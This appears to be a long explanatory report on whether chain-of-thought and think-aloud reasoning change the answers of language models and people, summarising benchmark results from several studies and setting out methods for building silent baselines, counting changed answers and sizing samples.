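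| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The figure for mathematics would be even higher without one of its four datasets, a set of very hard four-option science questions. On these questions, all 14 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without written reasoning, so the dataset could hardly show a gain. The average gain on the other three was about 37 points.

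The gain also depends on how well a model does without writing out its reasoning. On school-level word problems, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 18.5% to 85.4%, while the stronger GPT-4o improved from 58.8% to 95.8%. GPT-4o gained less because it already solved more than half of the problems directly. The older Llama 2 7B improved only from 6.9% to 29.6%, presumably because it got many individual steps wrong. Writing seems to help most when a model can do each step but not all of them at once.

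Some of the small differences in the other categories may have little to do with thinking. A program has to find the final answer in the model's response, which is harder when the answer follows long reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.5 points lower on commonsense questions when it wrote out its reasoning, but the program found no answer in about 3% of these responses, compared with almost none of the direct ones. If those responses counted as errors, they would account for most of the drop.

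Even when the average gain is small, gains on particular datasets can be larger. Commonsense scores rose by about 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to be split into steps, but fell by about 1 point on CommonsenseQA. In the three lowest categories of the table, Sprague and colleagues found 59 statistically reliable gains among 182 combinations of model and dataset, and almost half of these gains were on two versions of MMLU.

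### The equals sign

MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects at school, university and professional level. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning. On the rest, models did almost equally well with and without it.

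A question's subject predicts the gain from reasoning less well than whether the question asks for a calculation. Business, for example, was among the subjects with the largest gains because many of its questions ask for one.

A test developer could use the equals sign as a rough check on which items are likely to be reactive. But the sign may appear only in the response, so the sorting depends partly on what the model did. If a model writes an equation mainly when it has found a way to calculate the answer, the group with equals signs will contain many of its successes, and the sorting will exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Still, the result agrees with the comparison between datasets, which did not depend on the models' responses.

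Written reasoning could help a model with mathematics by helping it find a method or carry the method out. In one of the word problems, Courtney estimated a crowd at 48 people, and Kelly says that was 20% too many. A model has to recognize that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, then divide to get 40. To separate these stages, Sprague and colleagues had models first write the method as a short computer program. The models then either answered immediately or worked through the program step by step. In a third condition, a computer ran the program.

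Models usually had to work through the program to do well, and just having it did not account for most of the gain. Running the program on a computer worked even better. Chain-of-thought therefore seems to help mainly with carrying out calculations, which fits the idea that models use the text to store partial results.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

The near-zero averages outside mathematics and logic could hide losses as well as gains. To look for losses, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from psychology on which verbal thinking makes people do worse, and built much larger versions for models. Models should also do worse if the harm comes from the task itself or from the limits of language, but not if it comes from a limit that only people have, such as a small working memory.

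Chain-of-thought clearly hurt performance on three of the tasks. The table covers the four well-known models that were tested on at least two of these three. It lists results for direct answers first, then for chain-of-thought. For the task with exceptions, it shows how many rounds a model needed to learn the material, so higher is worse.

| Model | Artificial grammar | Faces | Categories with exceptions |
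|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 rounds |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 rounds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 rounds |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

In the grammar task, hidden rules determine which letters may follow one another. The model sees 15 strings that obey the rules and must decide whether a new string does too. Half of the new strings do, and the other half have one wrong letter, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not fall, so the harm varies even among models of the same generation.

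Liu and colleagues' most striking number, a drop of 36.3 points on this task, comes from comparing two different models. They could not turn off the built-in reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview, so they compared its score of 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored when answering directly on the same 440 strings. This comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between the models. GPT-4o scored about 62.5% with chain-of-thought, apparently on the same strings, so a comparison within one model would still show a loss of more than 30 points.

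In the face task, a model sees a photograph and has to find the same person among five others. All the faces fit the same description, including age group, eye color and hair type, so a model that relies on it can't tell them apart. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, although the loss was not statistically reliable for one. GPT-4o lost 13 points, close to the 16 points that people lost when they described a robber just before the lineup. The cause may be different, because people had to remember the robber's face for many minutes, while the models had all the pictures in front of them. Describing the face may have drawn the models away from details they could still have used, but it can't have damaged their memory of the first picture.

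The task with exceptions is a version of the one with ten vehicles and two companies, but each vehicle also has a unique license plate. The model guesses the category of each vehicle in turn, is told whether it was right, and repeats the list up to 15 times. When answering directly, GPT-4o usually got everything right by the second or third round. With chain-of-thought, it needed 331% more rounds on average and often never got all ten right. It settled at about eight out of ten, the number the general rule gets right, although the correct answers from earlier rounds were in its input.

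Models did as well with chain-of-thought as without it when the prompt firmly told them to match license plates, so they could still solve the task while writing out their reasoning. Without such a firm instruction, writing led them to look for a general rule, much as explaining seems to do in people. Their traces would therefore be a poor guide to how they answer directly.

#### Three tasks without a consistent loss

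On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues found gains, losses and changes too small to interpret. They attribute each result to a difference between people and models.

One task asks whether two statements contradict each other, such as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B." People become worse at noticing the contradiction if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o instead improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains a great deal of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data must also have included logic, lost 4 to 5 points on the same set.

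Another task shows two cups of different sizes, one of them partly full. The model has to choose how much water to put in the other so that, when the cups are tilted, the water reaches both rims at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models presumably have no experience of tilting cups to draw on, so reasoning in words wouldn't displace a better method. None of the five models showed a reliable difference, but with only 100 problems the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point difference.

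In the last task, the model reads a long list of good and bad features of four apartments and picks the best apartment. People who deliberated made worse choices than people who were distracted, probably because they could not remember all the features. A model can reread the list. When the best apartment was only slightly better than the next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 50% to 62% with chain-of-thought. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 42% to 6%, largely because it often gave no answer after reasoning.

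These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to change the tasks to suit models, and that the changes may have removed whatever causes the harm. The people who chose apartments, for example, saw each feature for only four seconds. Using the explanations to predict results on new tasks would test them better.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the tasks they had chosen using psychology research showed unusually large losses. Their 50 comparisons between direct answers and chain-of-thought had a larger average loss than any of 100,000 random groups of 50 drawn from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 50 comparisons came from only six tasks and included Llama's missing answers. Still, it suggests that experiments on people are a good place to look for tasks on which written reasoning harms models.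 All the models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, and the losses may be quite different in size for current models.

### The same model with and without its reasoning mode

Many models now have a reasoning mode, and asking a model in this mode to think step by step may change its answers very little, even if reasoning has a large effect. Comparing prompts has therefore become less informative, and researchers can learn more by testing the same model with the mode on and off.

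Three studies from 2026 include such comparisons outside mathematics. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks about the letters in a string, such as deciding whether it reads the same backward. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) uses short questions that most people find easy but that can mislead models. One asks whether to walk or sail to a nearby repair dock to get a boat fixed.

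| Task | Model | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes, no examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Palindromes, one example | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Palindromes, four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Beliefs about beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Beliefs about beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-32B | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Mental states in conversations (ToMATO) | Qwen3-8B | 70.5% | 64.8% |
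| Mental states in conversations (ToMATO) | Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Mixed theory of mind (ToMBench) | Qwen3-8B | 67.4% | 72.9% |
| Mixed theory of mind (ToMBench) | Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| Brainteasers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Brainteasers | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |

Six of these differences are gains and five are losses, all smaller than 10 points. By contrast, written reasoning doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score in Greenblatt's test on competition mathematics. The pattern Sprague and colleagues found with older models and prompts therefore seems to hold for reasoning modes too, at least on these tasks.

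#### Palindromes

Reasoning helped Qwen3.6-27B recognize palindromes when the prompt contained no examples, but hurt when it contained one or four. The loss with four examples is unlikely to be due to chance. The statistics that Larni and colleagues report for the 800 strings imply that 55 answers went from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right. Almost all the new errors were real palindromes that the model rejected. It recognized 77% of real palindromes with reasoning on, compared with 91% with reasoning off.

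Larni and colleagues suggest that a long trace can distort an answer that the model would have got right immediately. This doesn't explain why such traces helped when there were no examples. Gemma4-31B, the other model they tested in both modes, did about equally well either way on palindromes and three other tasks, where its scores were already high.

Turning off a model's thinking mode can change more than its reasoning. Larni and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-32B in a "non-thinking" setting that, by their account, does not stop the model from reasoning. Yet its accuracy at picking the longest of several strings was 43% in this setting and 99.8% in the normal one. The gap must come from something other than the absence of reasoning, perhaps how the software handled the output. Larni and colleagues therefore treat the mode as a switch that users can flip, and do not claim to have isolated the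 effect of the reasoning trace.

#### Theory of mind

Writing out reasoning steps helped the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one on HiToM questions, which ask what one person believes about another's beliefs, with up to four such layers. An easy question might ask where Anna thinks the ball is, and a harder one where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks it is. Written steps ought to help with these questions because a model has to keep track of who saw what.

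Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning tends to fail on hard questions. On HiToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

A simpler explanation may be that the losses in the table reflect a limit on response length at least as much as the reasoning. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens where they could. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English, the range where DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated, so many of these responses may have been cut off before the model could give an answer. When Gong and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if the limit had often cut it off.

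The study also shows that many answers can change even when the total score changes modestly. On the HiToM questions with four layers, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Reasoning produced a net gain of ten correct answers, but 88 answers changed between right and wrong. Some might also have changed between two runs in the same mode, but the researchers used settings that keep such variation low.

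#### Brainteasers

The gains on brainteasers are too small to be sure of. Tang describes running each of the 100 questions ten times, but also reports a total of 300 responses per model, which would be three runs each. The percentages fit a total of 300. If that total is right, reasoning gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine more correct answers and GPT-5.4 ten more.

Tang also reports large swings within the 20 question categories and calls this an overthinking paradox. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 27 points lower on questions about everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33 points higher on questions about what a speaker really wants. Each category has only five questions, each run three times, so these swings amount to four and five answers out of 15. With 20 categories and two models, a few swings this large could well arise by chance.

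The comparison may also understate the effect of reasoning, because Tang did not ask for the answer alone. A model with its reasoning mode off could still reason in its reply.

### Answers without a key

Many questions that people ask models have no agreed right answer, including moral dilemmas, survey questions and requests for a rating. Since researchers can't count correct answers on these, they have to detect reactivity by asking each question many times in both conditions and comparing how often the model gives each reply.

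Written reasoning can change a model's answers without changing their average. Suppose a model rates an essay from 1 to 5. Without written reasoning it gives a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time, and with reasoning it always gives a 3. The average is 3 in both cases, but every rating has changed. Anyone who used the model to grade essays would notice, because the grades would have become consistent.

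The apartment task is partly of this kind, since people disagree about what makes a good apartment. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much each feature would matter to an average tenant, and counted the apartment with the highest average as the right answer. Chain-of-thought mostly helped by this standard, and the traces show models adding up the importance of the features. But this standard favors models that add up ratings. Written reasoning moved the choices toward an explicit calculation, as it also seems to have done with gambles. Whether tenants would be happier in those apartments is a separate question, as it was with the students and their jam.

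Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured a shift in judgments more directly. A model reads a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gives its own estimate. The true figure is unknown. They score the estimate on a scale where 0 matches the average of the other sources and 1 matches one particular analyst. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an estimate of 65.5% scores 0.5.

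The analyst's message either states only a number or also describes a sound method with statistics. The table shows how much further the estimate moved toward the analyst's number when the message included the method and statistics, in conversations where every other source disagreed with the analyst.

| Model | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
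| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The reasoning mode made little difference to the Claude models, but it more than doubled the effect of the method on Qwen. When Qwen reasoned, its reliance on an analyst who gave no method fell by 0.14, while its estimates stayed about the same when the analyst did give one. With the figures of 82% and 49%, that drop would raise the estimate by 4 to 5 percentage points. A company that used Qwen for such estimates would get noticeably different numbers depending on the mode, and would have no correct answers to check them against.

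Reasoning did not fix a more obvious mistake. In some conversations, the analyst claimed a margin of error that was impossibly small for the number of customers. When Pradhan and Goley showed models this claim alone and asked for a review, almost all of them spotted the problem. Within the conversation, the impossible statistics moved the models' estimates toward the analyst's almost as much as valid ones did, whether reasoning mode was on or off. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the margin in about 15% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those.

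## How to build the comparison without verbalization

Reactivity is the difference between a verbalized condition and a silent one, so a fault in the silent condition distorts the estimate. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when it answers directly and 80% when it writes out its reasoning. If it reasons in writing on half of the questions it should have answered directly, its "direct" score rises to about 70%. The measured gain is then about 10 points, although the real gain is 20.

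### What people do in silence

Sokolov's recordings of the speech organs suggest that people can still talk to themselves when they are silent. Comparing a silent group with a group that thinks aloud therefore shows the effect of asking people to speak, but not how they would reason without words.

Comparing thinking aloud with ordinary silence is right for a test developer, since exam candidates can also talk to themselves silently. It is less useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether words help people reason. If thinking aloud makes no difference on some task, words may not help there, or the silent group may have been using them too. Having people recite numbers, as Ball and others did, can interfere with inner speech, but reciting is itself a task, so it isn't equivalent to ordinary silence.

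The comparison may also underestimate the effect of talking if it includes questions that make the silent group reflect, like the one Byrd and colleagues asked both groups after each answer.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Evaluators have a similar problem with models, but they can often see it because the unwanted reasoning usually appears in the output. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer without any working but left the model free to write more. In the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the model's answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

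One of their questions is about dividing 10 by 2/3. A Qwen model, told to give only the final answer, first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. In the forced baseline, it couldn't explain first and incorrectly answered "10 × 3/2."

The main experiment tested each of 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions, using 24 versions of the prompt. Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. Because a long answer may just repeat the question, they also had Claude Opus 5 check about 2,500 requested answers for any step toward the answer that the question didn't already state.

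| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a long answer | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Long answers that contained reasoning | 63% | 68% | 44% |
| Pairs of models that changed order | 20% | 21% | 18% |

Almost no short answers contained reasoning. The models therefore wrote out reasoning in just under 30% of the requested answers in mathematics and about 14% on BIG-Bench Hard. They gave long answers more often to harder questions.

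When the models did answer at length, their accuracy was closer to their accuracy with chain-of-thought than to their accuracy in the forced baseline. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long requested answers were correct. On the same questions, the models got 46.9% right with chain-of-thought and 17.7% right in the forced baseline.

The effect was especially large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its score on MATH-500 by 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the forced one (12.5 to 19.5). Qwen4-Max had given long answers to 79% of the requests, so the first figure alone could mislead an evaluator into thinking that the model hardly needs written reasoning for mathematics. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, chain-of-thought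 would improve only the 21% of answers that were short, and the expected gain would be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points. This is close to the measured 2.7, so the long answers seem to explain most of the gap between the two figures.

#### Which models gain most

Because some models reason without being asked much more than others, the choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more from chain-of-thought under each baseline. About one pair in five changed order. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. Using a different version of the prompt with the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

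The choice of baseline can change general conclusions about models. For example, researchers have reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series, each made up of models that differed only in size. On MATH-500, the pattern held in seven series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six with the requested baseline and all eight with the forced one, so the requested baseline doesn't always make the pattern look more common.

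Ariel and colleagues examined 20 earlier published comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers. Some of those 16 may still have had baselines with little reasoning, because they showed the model a few example questions followed by bare answers. When Ariel and colleagues did this on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The other comparisons probably understate the gains from chain-of-thought, at least for models that reason unasked.

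Prompts that only ask for the answer could also understate the harm from reasoning. Liu and colleagues used such prompts for the direct condition in their experiments on tasks where thinking hurts people. If a model reasoned in some of those replies, its direct score was too low, and reasoning did more harm than they reported.

### Turning off the reasoning mode

Turning a model's reasoning mode off may not be enough to keep reasoning out of its replies. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Inertia* with six models and three types of question. They first turned the mode off, or to its lowest setting if a model had no off switch. They then added a strict request to answer "directly without any reasoning." For four of the models, they also began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and let the model continue. GPT-5.5 judged whether the replies contained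 reasoning.

The table shows the share of replies with reasoning for all six models, and average accuracy for the four models for which Lei and colleagues could write the start of the reply.

| Type of question | Reasoning, mode off | Reasoning, strict request | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, strict request | Accuracy, reply begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
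| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

With the mode off, the models still reasoned in nearly every reply to the open-ended questions, but in the ordinary part of the reply. Studies that compare the mode on and off may therefore be comparing long reasoning with shorter reasoning, unless they check the replies.

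A question's format can affect how often a model reasons, even when its content stays the same. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. The model reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original questions, but in only 37% when the researchers rewrote them to propose an answer and ask whether it was correct. A developer who turns open questions into multiple-choice ones to make scoring easier may therefore also change how often the model reasons.

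### What forcing an answer can disturb

The forced baseline removes written reasoning, but it also makes the model continue a reply it didn't begin, which can affect the answer in other ways. When Lei and colleagues strictly asked for only the answer to yes-or-no questions, the models almost never reasoned in writing, so a forced opening had hardly any reasoning to remove. Accuracy still fell by 9 points when the researchers began the reply, which gives some idea of the size of these other effects.

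Some of this loss may come from how the models used the answer box. They sometimes left it empty, didn't close it, reasoned inside it or corrected their answer afterward, and Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer in the box. The 39-point fall on the open-ended questions must come partly from these problems and partly from the loss of reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

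Forcing seems to have disturbed the answers less in Ariel and colleagues' baseline. They compared forced answers with short requested answers to the same questions, since neither kind leaves much room for reasoning. In the median model, the short requested answers scored 0.1 points lower than the forced ones on MATH-500 and 3.4 points lower on GSM8K. This check covers only questions whose requested answers were short, and those questions tend to be easier.

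Some models did react strongly to the forced opening. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote out its working for only 4% of the MATH-500 requests. It got 36.2% right when asked for the answer and 50.7% right with the forced opening. Written reasoning can't explain this 14-point gain, because the forced opening prevents the model from writing any. An evaluator who used only the forced baseline would underestimate how much chain-of-thought improves on this model's ordinary short answers.

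Scoring can also create a false effect. On BIG-Bench Hard, a strict scoring program marked only 17.8% of Ministral 3 8B's forced answers correct, because the model often wrote them in a form the program did not accept. A more tolerant program marked 48.5% correct, which reduced the measured gain from chain-of-thought from 60 points to 34.

The requested baseline should be used to find out how a model will do when users ask for a short answer, with the same wording that users will see. The forced baseline should be used to find out what the model can compute without writing anything down, along with a check of how far the forced answers differ from short requested ones. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a large gap between them suggests that one of the baselines is faulty.

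The requested baseline needs more careful wording than the forced one. Ariel and colleagues tried six ways of asking for the answer on GSM8K. When the request didn't mention showing work, the models answered at length almost every time. When it forbade showing work "under any circumstances," they still answered at length a third of the time. Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% with all six requests.

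### When reasoning cannot be switched off

Evaluators can no longer run some of the strongest models without reasoning. Anthropic rejects any request to turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to its developer documentation page *Thinking*. OpenAI lists the same restriction for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the start of Claude Fable 5.2's reply, so evaluators can't use the forced baseline with this model either.

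An evaluator can still ask such a model for the answer alone, but the model may reason before it replies. A three-word reply can follow thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning, so an evaluator can't tell from the reply's length whether the model reasoned. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, though not what they contained. An evaluator should record this number for every answer.

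Claude Fable 5.2 uses reasoning selectively and may skip it on simple requests. The answers it gave without reasoning are therefore a biased sample to use as the silent condition. They will mostly be to questions that were easy for the model, so they will look better than direct answers to the whole set would.

Comparing a low reasoning setting with a high one avoids this problem, because the evaluator chooses the setting for each question. This comparison measures the effect of more reasoning compared with less, but it captures little of the effect of the first few steps, which may matter most. Another option is to test a related model that does have a reasoning switch, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, but related models can behave differently. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues got long answers to 41% of their requests from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training)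 and to 27% from a related model with 8 billion.

An evaluator may be unable to measure the full effect of written reasoning in these models, and should say so instead of presenting answers from a low reasoning setting as direct answers.

### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Comparing total scores can miss most of the effect of verbalization, even when the silent condition is sound. Suppose a model answers the same 200 items twice, once directly and once with written reasoning.

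| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 118 | 22 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 22 | 38 |

Between the two conditions, 44 of the model's 200 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Comparing only the scores would suggest no reactivity, because the model gets 140 right, or 70%, in each condition. The changed answers would matter much more than the equal scores to a developer who wanted to use the written reasoning to explain the direct answers.

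Statisticians usually compare paired right-or-wrong answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose results differ between the two conditions. If the condition makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method corrects eight errors among 20 items and introduces one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

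In the example with 200 items, the changes split evenly into 22 gains and 22 losses. McNemar's test therefore shows no sign of an effect, and it would show none if the split were 2 to 2 or 80 to 80. The test assesses whether gains outnumber losses, but does not measure how many answers changed.

#### How many changes are just noise

Some of the 44 changes are due to chance. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers will change when an evaluator reruns the same condition. If two runs without written reasoning differ on 16 of the 200 items, written reasoning seems to account for about 28 of the 44 changes.

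Identical runs can differ by much more than this. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice with the same prompt. It rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but its verdict changed on seven items. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues had six models make decisions about invented patients, such as whether to admit them to intensive care. When they repeated the same case, between 2.5% and 23.7% of the decisions changed, depending on the model.

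Subtracting 16 from 44 is only a rough correction, because it assumes that answers vary as much with reasoning as without it. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a single yes-or-no outcome, the expected rate of change between two conditions is exactly the average of their two rerun rates plus the square of the difference in their probabilities of a yes.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right directly and a 70% chance with reasoning. Two direct runs will disagree 50% of the time, and two runs with reasoning will disagree 42% of the time. A direct run and a run with reasoning will disagree 50% of the time, the same rate as two direct runs. This is the average of the two within-condition rates, 46%, plus 4 points from the squared difference in probability (0.2² = 0.04). An evaluator who reran only the direct condition would conclude that reasoning had no effect on this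 item, even though it raised the chance of a right answer by 20 points.

Both conditions therefore need reruns. If two runs with reasoning also differ on 16 of the 200 items, the estimate of 28 extra changes stands. If they differ on 40, the average across the two conditions rises to 28, and the estimate of extra changes drops to 16.

A better method is to run every item many times in each condition and compare the model's accuracy on each item. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this to study a different influence, a long passage of meaningless words placed before the question. They ran each question 20 times with such passages and 20 times without. GPT-4.1's average score on one set of questions did not change, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points beyond what random variation would explain.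 Equal average scores with and without written reasoning are therefore poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't change answers.

Researchers can't do the same with people, because people can't completely forget what they thought the first time (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Someone who has solved an item silently won't come to it fresh when asked to think aloud. But researchers can compare a silent group's success rate on each item with a talking group's. If talking lowers the rate on some items and raises it on others by more than chance would explain, it has probably changed how people solve them, even if the group averages match.

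### How many people it takes

Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect in people. Suppose silent people get 70% of answers right and talking lowers this to 65%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

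The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part is the random variation in right-or-wrong answers, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares this difference, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many answers.

If each person gave one answer, the two groups would need about 2,740 people. The studies in the 2011 meta-analysis averaged about 37 participants, and Russo and colleagues had only six students for each combination of task and method.

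People usually answer many items, which helps less than it may seem. If each student solved 45 problems, as in that experiment, 30 students per group would produce 1,350 answers, but one student's answers are not independent. If any two answers from the same student have a correlation of 0.1, that student's 45 answers carry about as much information as eight independent ones, so the researcher would need about 165 students in each group.

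Showing that talking makes no meaningful difference is no easier. If talking has no effect, an equivalence test needs about 1,440 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a change of 5 points or more in either direction.

Researchers need fewer people if everyone works in both conditions on different items, since differences in ability then largely cancel out. But the first condition may affect how people work in the second. Someone who has just spent half an hour thinking aloud may be more reflective in the silent half. To check for this, researchers can randomize the order and see whether the effect is the same among people who began in silence.

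This comparison is much easier to run with models than with people, because an evaluator can use the same items in both conditions and repeat each one as often as the budget allows. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in a programming test. If the models answered separate sets of problems, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically reliable. If both answer the same problems, 8 points are enough, and averaging many runs per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4. However, repeating the same 164 problems can't show whether the result would hold for other problems.

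### A procedure for checking reactivity

The following steps work for people and, with the changes noted, for models.

1. **Set the margin first.** Decide before collecting any data how large a change in accuracy would matter, and write it down. For an exam, this could be the smallest change that would noticeably affect how many candidates pass. Then calculate the sample size. If it is out of reach, the study can still look for large effects, but it shouldn't be used to call talking harmless.

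2. **Choose items that leave room for change.** Russo and colleagues tried out their problems beforehand and kept those that between 50% and 90% of people solved. Items that nearly everyone gets right can't show an improvement, and items that nearly everyone gets wrong can't show much harm.

3. **Keep the instructions neutral.** Give both groups the same words about speed and accuracy, and the same practice. Ask the talking group only to say what they are thinking, without mentioning reasons or suggesting that talking will help. Keep reminders to a minimum and, as Russo and colleagues advise, train people in thinking aloud beforehand instead. The researcher should be equally present for both groups.

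4. **Assign people at random.** Volunteers who are happy to talk may also be better at the task. With a model, give it every item in both conditions, and start a new conversation each time so that it can't see its earlier answers.

5. **Try several wordings.** With models, test at least four versions of the request for a direct answer. On GSM8K, rewording that one sentence changed which of two models gained more in 13% of the pairs that Ariel and colleagues compared. Wording matters with people too, as the dispute over telling students to voice "anything you read" shows.

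6. **Check the silent condition.** Ask silent participants at the very end whether they did anything unusual, such as whispering. With models, use both the requested and the forced baseline where possible, and report how many requested answers ran long and how many reasoning tokens the model used. Read a sample of the long answers, since length alone does not prove that a model reasoned.

7. **Separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones.** Have someone who doesn't know the condition check a sample of the answers that the scoring program rejected.

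8. **Count changes as well as totals.** With models, rerun both conditions and report how many answers changed beyond the usual variation. With people, compare success rates item by item.

9. **Report time together with accuracy.** Russo and colleagues found seven earlier studies that had checked for reactivity as a side issue, and none had detected any. But some of them had measured only accuracy or only time, and could have missed a change in the other. For a timed test, also report how many items people finished. For a model, give the number of tokens it wrote.

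10. **Publish the result either way.** Russo and colleagues worried that researchers who find that talking changes their results tend to drop the study. If so, the published record makes thinking aloud look safer than it is. A confidence interval for the change in accuracy is useful even from a small study, because others can combine it with their own.

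## What a trace can say about an answer given without one

Suppose an evaluator has a model's direct answers to 200 addition problems and wants to know how the model reached them. She runs the problems again with written reasoning, and the traces show the model adding column by column and carrying correctly. She concludes that it also added column by column when it answered directly. Her conclusion rests on two premises:

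1. Each trace accurately describes how the model reached the answer at the end of it.
2. The model reaches its answers in the same way when it writes no trace.

The first premise is about faithfulness and the second is about reactivity. A test developer who uses think-alouds to explain exam scores needs both premises to hold for students.

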